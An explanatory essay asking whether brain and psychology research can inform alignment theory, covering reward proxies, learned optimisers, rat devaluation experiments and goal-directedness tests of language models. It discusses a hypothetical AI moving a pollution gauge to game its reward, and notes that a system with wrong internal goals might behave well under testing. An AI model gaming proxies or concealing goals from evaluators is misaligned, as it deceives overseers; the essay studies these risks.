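# Whether the study of human brains and psychology can inform the theory of optimisation and AI alignment

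## The question and the background it needs

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Researchers disagree about where to look for ideas. Some turn to neuroscience and psychology because people pursue almost every kind of goal, sometimes care about one another, and have brains that can be studied. Others prefer to use mathematics and computer science to develop a theory of all goal-directed systems, meaning systems whose actions depend on the results they expect from those actions and how much they value those results.

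Suppose an engineer is building an AI to keep a river clean. She wants its actions to depend on the state of the river, not on the reading of the pollution gauge, which the AI could also improve by moving the gauge upstream of the sewage outlet. One colleague advises her to study people, because many people care about rivers and few of them would feel they had succeeded after tampering with the gauge. Something in their brains and upbringing produced that attitude, and it would be useful to know what. Another colleague thinks she should work out the mathematics of agents. People are the product of one evolutionary history, and she needs to know what any system will do once it plans well enough to notice the trick with the gauge, even if it is nothing like a brain.

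### Three questions

The colleagues may not be disagreeing as much as they think, because "can we learn from people?" runs together three questions:

1. Can the study of brains inform a general theory of optimisation? Optimisation is a process that reliably moves a system towards a small set of outcomes that rank high by some criterion, and an optimiser is a system that does this, though definitions differ on whether to judge it by behaviour or by inner workings. With a good theory the engineer could predict which systems, of whatever design, will go for the gauge.
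2. Can it show how training produces goals? Every adult who cares about rivers was once an infant who had never heard of them, and something that happened in between made the difference.
3. Can it reveal what people want? Anglers, swimmers and barge operators want different things from the same river, and the engineer has to aim at something.

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A theorem about all optimisers would apply equally to a machine that cleans the river and one that poisons it, so it could not be used to work out what the anglers want. A complete account of how a child comes to love a river might depend on hormones, parents and a brain that takes two decades to mature, in which case it would explain one way of acquiring a goal but add little to the general theory. Perfect knowledge of what everyone along the bank wants would give the engineer a specification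 but no method for training a system to pursue it.

People disagree about how general an answer has to be. *Neuroscience and Alignment*, a forum post, recommends decoding human values from the brain. In the comments, the poster said that the right account of values need only be general enough to cover brains and machine-learning systems. A commenter replied that even this was probably too demanding, because requiring the method to fit brains as well would make the job harder than necessary. The commenter thought researchers short of time should work on the AI system they have and then steer it with human preferences.

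### What neuroscientists and psychologists study

Neuroscientists study the nervous system's cells, the connections between them, their electrical and chemical activity, and how that activity gives rise to behaviour. Psychologists study perception, memory, choice, development and social life, mostly through what people do and report. The fields overlap, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) defines neuroscience broadly enough to include fine-grained recordings from animal brains, scans and scalp recordings of human brains, and experiments that measure only behaviour.

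They sort this work using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation for a brain. For a thirsty rat in a maze, a computational explanation describes the task, which is to reach water without wasting effort. An algorithmic explanation describes the procedure and the representations, perhaps a stored map that the rat searches for a route. An implementation-level explanation describes the cells and synapses (the junctions between neurons) that hold the map and carry out the search.

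The choice of level matters for alignment. A researcher who wants to borrow the brain's method of forming goals might need to understand only the task and the algorithm, while one who wants to simulate a brain must also understand the cells. Mineault and colleagues expect simulations that detailed to be many years away. They also think ignoring the cells is risky, because nobody can say in advance which details make human behaviour robust.

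### How developers train an AI system

Today's general-purpose AI systems run on neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of layers of simple units, which engineers call neurons by loose analogy with brain cells. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that a network of $N$ units in which every unit connects to every other has about $N^2$ weights, so a thousand units need about a million.

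Training often begins with random weights, and the network's first outputs are noise. The training program feeds in an example, say a photograph of a giraffe, and compares the output with the right answer. It expresses the error as a single number, the loss $L$. Then it adjusts every weight $w$ a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

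Here $\partial L/\partial w$ is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and $\eta$ is a small step size. After many repetitions the network gives good answers, even about photographs it has never processed before. Nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first layers of an image network might come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces.

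Developers of language models apply the procedure in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses, often with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal of success. The reward function is the rule that assigns this signal to situations or actions. Berg (2021) gives a simple example in *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory*, which explains the ideas of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. An agent has to find its way through a maze, and the reward function gives it +10 for reaching the end. The agent builds a map of the maze from experience. It also learns values for the choices at each junction,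 perhaps +5 for turning left and −5 for turning right, and a planner uses those values to choose a route. The programmer sets only the reward for reaching the end, while the agent learns the map and the values, which can be wrong.

In the river example, suppose the reward function reads the gauge and nobody moved the gauge during training. A system that aims at a clean river and one that aims at a low reading would have collected the same rewards, so the engineer cannot tell from the rewards which one they have built. The reward function uses the gauge as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and the proxy is imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification. The system may also have a separate problem, called goal misgeneralisation, in which it has learned a goal that fits all its training but produces the wrong behaviour in new conditions. A better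 gauge would help with misspecification but might do nothing about misgeneralisation.

The reward used to train a language model often comes from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward the outputs that people prefer, though in mathematics and programming they can reward answers that a program has verified. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgement also enters at every other stage, from the choice of training data to the auditing of finished systems. Psychologists know a fair amount about how such judgements go wrong. Adding an irrelevant third option can reverse a person's choice between two others, an arbitrary number can pull a later estimate towards it, and people tend to stop searching at the first option that seems good enough.

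### What alignment means

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes alignment research as the study of how to make AI do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with people still able to oversee and control it. Other definitions emphasise values or social norms, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted.

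Much of the difficulty lies in the word "intend". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates several things an AI system might align with. Suppose the engineer tells her system to bring the reading below five. A system that aligns with her instructions could comply by moving the gauge. One that aligns with her intentions would clean the water. But even clearly stated intentions can be faulty. If she has forgotten about the fish, the system might sterilise the river, when she would want it to draw on her wider values instead. A system might also align with the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, such as where they choose to swim.

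None of these gives her a fixed target. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes human values as hidden from direct observation, dependent on context, different between people and cultures, and changing over time. So the question of what people want has to be addressed before the engineering is finished, because the answer affects what would count as success.

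Funders, at least, have not sided with either of the engineer's two colleagues. The first 60 grants that UK AISI announced, chosen from more than 800 applications, went to mathematicians and learning theorists as well as cognitive scientists.

### Natural selection and learning within a life

Natural selection and within-lifetime learning both shape a person. Natural selection changes a species' genomes over many generations, because individuals whose genes help them leave more surviving offspring pass on more copies of those genes. Within-lifetime learning changes a single brain through experience, and the person does not pass those changes on genetically.

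Experiments on deer mice illustrate the difference. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. When a mother of one species raises pups of another, the pups dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so the pattern must come from the genome. Most behaviour combines innate tendencies with learning. In Zador's hypothetical example, a fruit-eating animal might evolve a tendency to look for trees, but each individual would have to learn where the local groves are.

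The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. Zador estimates that a human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least $10^{3}$ synapses each, or $10^{14}$ connections. Specifying the target of one connection among $10^{11}$ neurons takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so a full wiring diagram would need about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits. The genome has about $3 \times 10^{9}$ letters at two bits each, or $6 \times 10^{9}$ bits, which is too few by a factor of roughly 600,000 even if it encoded nothing else. (The roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, is small enough for its genes to specify every connection.) Human genes must therefore supply rules for growing a brain instead of a finished plan, and they have no room to describe any particular river. A person who loves the Thames must have come to love it during life, though natural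 selection had predisposed their brain to love something.

Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of optimisation and learning as an inner loop, and argues that the training of an artificial network has to do the work of both. Training resembles evolution in its starting point and its need for data. Animals are born with elaborate wiring, whereas developers often start networks from a random state, as *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) also notes. One network Zador cites needed more than ten million labelled examples, and a child would have to ask a question every second for about four months to gather as many. Training resembles learning in that it alters the strengths of connections directly, as experience does in a brain, while selection can change the wiring only through the genome.

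The evidence humans provide about AI depends on what AI training is compared to. If training is like natural selection, the developer's training criterion corresponds to reproductive success, and the relevant evidence is how far human desires have strayed from it. If training is more like learning within a lifetime, the reward function corresponds to the brain's innate rewards, such as the pleasure of food or company, and the relevant evidence is how a child's experience of those rewards develops into an adult's values. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about humans and still draw opposite lessons for AI because they compare training to different processes.

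### The arguments in brief

Those who want to learn from people offer these reasons:

- People are the only known agents with general intelligence, as Mineault and colleagues put it in 2024, and they can also cooperate and cope with unfamiliar situations, so the brain is the natural place to look for how one system can do all of this.
- Anyone who understood the brain's algorithms completely would, as Berg argues, possess a recipe for a general intelligence at least as well aligned with human values as a typical person.
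- AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have explored little of what signals should drive the learning, and that, according to Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, is where the brain has most left to teach.
- Brains are open to measurement, which for the poster of *Neuroscience and Alignment* makes the transfer of human values to a machine a technical problem more than a philosophical one.
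- Alignment training depends on human judgements whatever the AI looks like inside, so Voudouris and colleagues hold that the sciences of human judgement have a major part to play.

The sceptics reply:

- The brain is so complicated that nobody will understand it in time to help.
- Thorough knowledge of one optimiser does not show which of its features belong to optimisers in general.
- Aeroplanes do not work like birds, and in AI itself simple general methods with vast computing power have beaten hand-crafted designs, including those that borrowed from the brain.
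- Human beings wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, which makes them a doubtful model of safety.
- Human decency may depend on human limits: a commenter on *Neuroscience and Alignment* compared moral reasoning to a puddle that fits its hole, and doubted that the fit would survive a move to a brain 357 times larger.

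## What counts as an optimiser, and whether a person is one

Both sides of the dispute assume that a person is an optimiser, but whether this is true depends on the definition. Alignment researchers have used at least four definitions. A person planning a holiday meets all of them, but the same person driving to work without thinking about it meets only some.

### Four definitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, judges by results. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he suggests ranking every possible outcome by the agent's preferences, then asking how probable it was that chance alone would produce something at least as good as the actual outcome $x$:

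$$\text{optimisation power} = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)}\ \text{bits}$$

Ten light switches have 1,024 possible settings. If all are equally likely and someone gets the setting she likes best, the probability of doing as well by chance is 1/1,024, so the result is worth 10 bits. Her fourth favourite would be worth 8 bits, because the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 4/1,024.

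The answer depends heavily on the baseline. If the switches are stiff and sit in her favourite setting half the time anyway, the same result is worth one bit. A later forum post, *How to measure optimisation power*, asks what counts as a random try when someone calls a solution one in a million (19.9 bits). One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noticed that a good result can be evidence against an optimiser. If any optimiser present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit success looks more like luck.

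Yudkowsky also needs to know what the agent prefers. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips is very improbable, and some mind might have wanted exactly that sequence. He therefore assumes a preference only when doing so shortens the whole description of what one observes, including the statement of the preference itself. By this rule, there is no need to suppose that a two-headed coin wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is shorter and predicts just as well.

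He offers this as a rule for when to take the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For Dennett, the attribution is justified when it is useful. For example, a chess player does better by assuming that the computer is trying to win than by tracing its circuits. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes how MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. A decision is goal-directed towards a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) to the extent that one can predict the decision by assuming it maximises that function. A mouse in a maze gets the lowest score for pursuing the cheese if it wanders at random, and the highest if it takes the uniquely best turn at every junction.

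In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as a part of the physical world that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. The definition does not refer to preferences. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. A building crew is similar, since it will rebuild a wall that somebody knocks down. Billiard balls are not an optimising system, because nudging one ball changes where they come to rest.

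This definition includes things that nobody would call agents. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak example. A tree is a much stronger one because it can regrow from a stump, but it has no separate part that optimises the rest. Flint therefore prefers the term "optimising system" to "optimiser". He distinguishes a robot from a ball by what he calls retargetability. Changing a few memory cells can send a vase-carrying robot to a new destination, whereas generally no microscopic change will make the ball settle somewhere else.

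*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) instead defines an optimiser by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Two systems could therefore behave identically even though only one of them is an optimiser on this definition.

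### Learned optimisers and their objectives

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to define optimisers by their internal workings because they were asking when training will produce one. Training is itself a search through possible settings of a network's weights, and they call the criterion for that search the *base objective*. Usually the result is a network that does its job without searching for anything. But training might also find a network that carries out its own search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Such a network is a learned optimiser (their "mesa-optimiser"), and the criterion it uses to choose between plans is its *learned objective* (their "mesa-objective"). Programmers don't write the learned objective; it is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance during training.

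"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a *behavioural objective*, the objective an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Even a brick has a behavioural objective in this sense, though it only restates how the brick behaves.

In their example of how these objectives can differ, an agent learns to run mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that learns to reach doors scores perfectly, and so does one that learns to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent navigates just as skilfully to the furniture. The engineer on the river has the same difficulty if her system might be aiming at the gauge.

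Their other illustration is natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced brains that pursue many other things as well. They warn that the analogy does not hold up under close scrutiny.

### Thermostats, commuters and planners

Here is how the four definitions apply to a thermostat set to 20 °C, to a person who jumps at a bang or drives her usual route to work, and to the same person planning a journey.

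| Definition | Thermostat | Reflex or routine | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | A few bits: 4 if the temperature was equally likely to fall in any of 16 bands and the thermostat holds it in the best one | Some bits whenever the result is good, however it came about | Often many bits |
| Intentional stance | Works, but "the heating comes on below 20 °C" predicts as well | Works on weekdays, fails on the Saturday when she sets out for the shops and ends up at the office | Works well, because her destination is easier to predict than each turn |
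| Optimising system | Yes, within the heater's power | Weakly: the routine copes with heavy traffic but not with a closed road | Yes: a closed road changes her route and not her destination |
| Internal search | No | Not at that moment | Yes |

Luck, habit and foresight can all produce the same number of bits in the top row, so that measure is a poor guide to what a system will do next, even if it describes well what the system has achieved. The other three definitions are more helpful for prediction, and they differ from one another in the middle column.

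On AXRP, his podcast about AI safety, Daniel Filan asked Evan Hubinger whether he, Filan, was a learned optimiser and, if so, what his objective was. Filan said that he often jumps at noises, follows his calendar, or cooks because he is hungry, and seldom compares all possible sequences of actions. Hubinger replied that searching before every movement would take far too much computation, but a person can follow rules of thumb most of the time and occasionally use search to revise them. He thought people clearly search and plan at least some of the time, which makes them learned optimisers "of a form", but he called them "relatively non-central" and would not choose them as his first example. They matter because evolution is the only training process known to have produced a highly intelligent system. Hubinger did not claim to know the objective, and said that people have been trying to work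 out what human values are "for forever".

Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was even further from the central case. Its behavioural objective was clearly to win, but internally it might have relied on a large collection of rules of thumb, with little search. He agreed that the thermostat had something like a behavioural objective and no internal one.

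If people search only part of the time, anyone using them as evidence about learned optimisers needs to know when they are searching. People's introspective reports may be unreliable, and rats can't give any, so psychologists developed experiments to detect search.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions, which an animal performs because of the result it expects, from habits, which a cue triggers because reward followed the action in the past. While the reward stays attractive the two look the same. Adams and Dickinson separated them in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, by making the reward unattractive:

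1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rats eat pellets and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After several pairings they lose their appetite for the pellets. Rats in a comparison group also become ill, but not after eating those pellets.
3. The lever returns, and pressing it now delivers nothing.

The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others. Pressing had never made them ill, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are now disgusting. Rats acting purely from habit would have pressed as much as before, since the illness did not weaken the link between the lever and pressing.

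*Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 rat experiment, shows why the test has to be unrewarded. When pressing delivered no pellets, rats with the aversion pressed as much as rats without it. Once pressing delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. If the experimenters had run only the rewarded test, they would have mistaken these rats for goal-directed ones, when the rats might just have been learning that pressing now led to something nasty.

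Whether a rat passes depends partly on how much training it has had. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, reports that rats generally press less for a devalued reward after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. Damage to the prefrontal cortex also makes behaviour look habitual, while disrupting the dopamine supply to the striatum makes it look goal-directed. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats that had learned to prefer a saccharin lever to a cocaine lever developed an aversion to saccharin, and their intake of it fell from 26.9 ml to 4.3 ml. In a test without rewards, they still favoured the saccharin lever as strongly as rats with no aversion.

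In 1985 Dickinson proposed that habits form when an animal stops experiencing any connection between how much it presses a lever and how much reward it gets, so the amount of training may not be what matters. A well-trained rat presses so steadily that it rarely experiences what happens when it presses less. He supported this by showing that a weak connection from the start made habits more likely even after limited training.

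Passing the devaluation test shows that an animal is goal-directed, but not that it is an optimiser in Hubinger's sense. *Predictive representations* discusses a rival explanation in which the brain stores, for each action, a prediction $M$ of the situations that will follow. It can then calculate the action's value from the current reward $R$ of each situation $s$:

$$\text{value of action } a = \sum_{s} M(a, s)\,R(s)$$

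If pressing leads to a pellet with weight 0.9 and the pellet's value drops from 1 to −1, the value of pressing drops from 0.9 to −0.9. The animal stops pressing without simulating any plans.

### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment changes a reward's value once, but Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a game for people in which the value of the rewards drifts throughout (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011).

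In each round, the player first picks symbol A or B. A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. The player then picks one of that screen's two options, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying out money.

The informative rounds are those with a rare transition. Suppose the player picks A, lands unexpectedly on yellow, and wins. A player who repeats whatever worked will pick A again. A player who uses a mental map of the game will reason that yellow now looks good and that B usually leads there. If the win raises her estimate of yellow by 0.10, it raises the expected value of A by $0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.03$ and that of B by $0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.07$, so she should be more inclined to switch to B. Psychologists call the repeating strategy *model-free* and the map-using strategy *model-based*.

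Seventeen people each played 201 rounds, and they did both. Overall, a win made players more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. The researchers fitted each player's choices with a mixture:

$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}$$

The median $w$ was 0.39. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in a region that researchers had associated with purely model-free reward prediction errors. This suggests that the brain does not keep planning and repetition completely separate.

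The value of $w$ varies. A 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, found an average of 0.63. The game also gives people little reason to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planners earned no more than repeaters, so a sensible player might not bother to plan. The labels can also be disputed. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines the possibility that some players plan a sequence of actions as a single move. Someone who plans "A, then left" this way and repeats it after a win will look model-free even on rare transitions, although she chose the whole sequence deliberately.

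### The trouble with giving people habits

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in the laboratory by making people practise, which should be easy if long practice turns actions into habits. They failed each time, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recount in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* After far more training than the task required, healthy people were still sensitive to the value of the outcome.

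Some people do fail devaluation tests. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses as well as other participants did, but more often kept making them after hearing that some of the rewards were now worthless. They also knew less about which response earned which reward. Their habits might be unusually strong, or their goal-directed control unusually weak. De Wit and colleagues think weak control is the better explanation, because if repetition alone built overpowering habits, it should have done so in at least one of their own five experiments, and it did not.

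Dickinson's idea suggests another reason for the failures, since extra practice need not hide the connection between effort and reward. Either way, people in these short and rather artificial tasks stayed more responsive to outcomes than Filan's account of life on autopilot would suggest. The evidence therefore supports Hubinger's cautious answer. People act to achieve outcomes much of the time, and they use a mental map of the situation for some of their choices. Hubinger's definition requires searching through alternatives, and neither experiment directly measures how often people do this.

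### Testing machines for goals

The engineer would like to run such experiments on her river-cleaning system. Researchers have already adapted several of them for language models, which changed the experiments' meaning in some ways.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

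$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{best performance its abilities allow} - \text{random performance}}$$

In one task the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower, but it can measure the blocks only with a noisy ruler. The researchers test how well it measures blocks when that is its only task, then simulate the towers it could build with that skill. GD is the fraction of the possible gain over random towers that the model achieves, so a model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it builds to 16.6 cm, then GD is $(16.6 - 15)/(17 - 15) = 0.8$.

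Most of the models tested in spring 2025 fell short of that. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. A prompt urging the model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. Much better models have appeared since, so the method will stay relevant longer than the scores.

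It measures something closer to diligence than to what Adams and Dickinson tested. A model that measured everything ten times out of habit would also score highly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem with another of their metrics, the number of measurements a model takes before it stops, because models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. A model that stops early might be serving another aim its developers trained into it, such as keeping its answers short.

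The two-step task is easy to turn into text. *CogBench* (2024) includes it in a set of psychology experiments for language models, as a measure of how model-based their choices are. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave Llama, Meta's language model, a version with fruit and points while recording its internal activity. Unlike rats, language models are trained on many psychology papers, and Schulz and Scheuber warn that a model can produce a human pattern of responses by continuing the text it learned from. They audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none of those on text-trained models had ruled out this explanation with a test. The audit was not about planning, but the same doubt applies to the two-step task because it has been in print since 2011.

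Their own proposal is a devaluation experiment on an agent that has learned from rewards. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy much longer. The experimenters then make one reward worthless, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent it has no value, and test both copies without feedback. They also check whether each copy can still identify which response earns which reward. As a further control, an untrained copy reads a description of the training history. If it behaves like the trained copies, the description alone could have produced the result.

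Schulz and Scheuber do not expect the behaviour to settle the matter even then, because a simple task has many possible solutions. They would also silence the pathway that links the cue directly to the response. If the agent then stops working for the worthless reward, habit had been overriding its goals. If it carries on, its goal-directed control is at fault. This test works only if the experimenters can tell the agent's two pathways apart, and nobody knows how often that will be possible in a large network.

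### What behaviour cannot settle

Hubinger gave Filan a general argument for looking inside an agent. Suppose agents are trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. One that aims for the exit, one that aims for the arrow and one that has no objective, only suitable reflexes, could all make the same moves. Watching them in those mazes would not tell them apart, but they would behave differently in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle.

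Devaluation is a partial answer, because it changes the one thing on which two explanations differ. The engineer can do the same by moving the gauge, but she can separate only the explanations she has thought of. A capable system also poses a problem that a rat does not, because the rat doesn't know it is in an experiment about habits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system with the wrong internal goals might behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals.

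Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that goal-directedness is an objective quantity. If the mouse reliably reaches the cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each of these divides into finer possibilities. They argue that a score measures only how well a particular formal model fits the mouse. They think looking inside the mouse has the same problem, since researchers must first decide which internal states count as goals.

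No experiment will pick out one exact goal from an endless list, but an engineer rarely needs that. Feeding the mouse first would show whether hunger matters, and swapping the Cheddar for Brie would show whether the type of cheese does. For the river, it is very useful to know whether the system's goal is clean water or a low reading, even if finer questions about that goal are never answered.

Arghal and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence in a study of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a grid to a goal square and could see the whole grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress from text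 about games. This clearly resembles a habit, but it was not a devaluation test, since the key had never helped the model in that grid.

They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The resulting maps were blurred but usually put the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. A behavioural test would have counted those moves as failures to pursue the goal, but the model may have been pursuing it with an inaccurate map.

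Evidence from a system's internals can also mislead. Filan described a program with a variable named "my_utility", which holds the length of a path, and a function named "my_maximizer", which was mistakenly written to minimise. Someone who could read only the names would conclude that the program looks for long paths, when it finds the shortest. A probe can mislead in a similar way, by finding information that a network contains but doesn't use in its decisions. Arghal and colleagues used probes to read a map from a model's internal activity, and altered that activity to move the goal or the agent. The model's choices changed only when they altered all layers at once, at particular points in the text. Altering single layers where the probes had read the map had no effect, so they have not yet shown that the model uses the map to make its choices.

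## Understanding optimisation in general and understanding one optimiser

Even if people are optimisers, studying them may be a poor way to learn about optimisation. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Alignment needs principles that hold for many possible minds, because nobody knows what future AI systems will be like.
2. The human brain is only one kind of mind, and it is full of accidents of its history.
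3. Facts about one kind of mind do not reveal which of its features other minds must share.

If all three are true, brain research is unlikely to lead to the theory that alignment needs.

Clocks illustrate the third premise. Someone who had studied only a pendulum clock could know everything about it and still believe that keeping time requires a swinging weight. A quartz watch keeps time without one. Both have a part that repeats at a steady rate, but nothing in the pendulum clock shows that this is the feature that matters.

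### The case for maximum generality

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who develops mathematical theories of safe AI, defended the first premise in an interview with Will Petillo. She defines an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses those models to make long-term plans. She wants to formalise this definition and study everything that follows from it. The theory would cover AI systems but also "humans, potential aliens, or whatever".

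Her reasons for seeking a general theory are partly practical. Today's algorithms may not be the ones that produce human-level AI, so a theory of them could be out of date by the time anyone needs it. She also thinks that the meaning of "aligned" is a question about agents in general. Finally, she argues that without a theory nobody can safely extrapolate from measurements of existing systems, because a trend may hold for a long time and then break. Climate scientists know why carbon dioxide warms the planet. She compares AI researchers to climate scientists who have only noticed that carbon dioxide and temperature rise together, and who could argue indefinitely about whether one causes the other.

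One of her starting points is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are computer programs that might be generating its observations. It considers every possible program and gives one that is $\ell$ bits long a starting weight of

$$2^{-\ell}$$

so a 10-bit program starts out 1,024 times as probable as a 20-bit one. AIXI then discards the programs that conflict with its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over the rest.

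AIXI can be defined without studying brains, but nobody can build it, because some of the programs it would have to run never finish and no general method can identify which. Kosoy's research programme is meant to fix this and other faults, such as AIXI's assumption that the outside world is simpler than the agent. AIXI would also pursue any reward function it was given, and Kosoy calls it "very, very, very not safe".

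Kosoy also supports the second premise, at least for values. She says people care about love, friendship and beauty because of "complicated accidents of evolution", and most possible minds would care about none of them. She draws on Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, who wrote that there is a basin of attraction around capability but none around alignment. Enough trial and error in a complicated world will tend to produce capable agents, as evolution did, much as marbles released anywhere in a bowl end up at the bottom, but nothing similar draws agents towards human values.

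If this is right, the second premise is less true of some parts of the mind than of others. The brain's methods of learning and planning may be fairly typical of capable agents, since many different processes would tend to produce similar methods, while its fondness for music may be an accident. So Kosoy's argument is compatible with brains informing a general theory of how agents learn and plan, even if they can't inform one of what agents want.

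### Marr's three levels

David Marr devised his three levels of explanation (the task, the procedure and the physical parts) after one of his theories disappointed him. In 1969 he had proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is a memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million large cells can learn more than 200 patterns. Marr (1982) recalls in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that later evidence suggested something like this might be correct. But the theory did not show how to program a mechanical arm. It implied that a versatile arm would need a large, simple memory, without explaining why or what the memory should contain.

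He concluded that something was missing, and used a supermarket cash register to show what each level adds:

- **Computational:** the register adds. Marr derives this from rules that shoppers would accept: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the items doesn't affect the bill, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Mathematicians can prove that these rules define addition, so a register that multiplied the prices would be wrong whatever its design.
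- **Algorithmic:** the register might represent prices as ordinary decimal numbers and add them from right to left, carrying when a column exceeds 9. With binary numbers the steps would be different, and with Roman numerals they would be much harder.
- **Implementation:** gears, transistors and a child with a pencil can all carry out the same algorithm.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, and his work on depth perception illustrates this. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm by which the brain might combine the images from the two eyes. They later concluded from experiments on human vision that the brain does not use it. They proposed another algorithm that fitted the evidence better, but kept the same account of the task and of what makes a solution correct.

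A general theory of optimisation would belong mostly at the computational level, whereas neuroscientists mostly measure cells and circuits. Marr warned that studying perception through neurons alone is "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers", whose shape makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

Many neuroscientists accept this, but Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, argues that Marr's advice to begin with the task has a poor record on hard problems. It worked for sound localisation, where Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948 a circuit that could locate sounds from the difference in their arrival times at the two ears, long before anyone had evidence of such circuits. But Marr's own programme for vision led to dead ends, and computer scientists eventually did better by training networks on large collections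 of images. No theory of navigation had led neuroscientists to expect grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around, and they discovered these cells by recording from brains.

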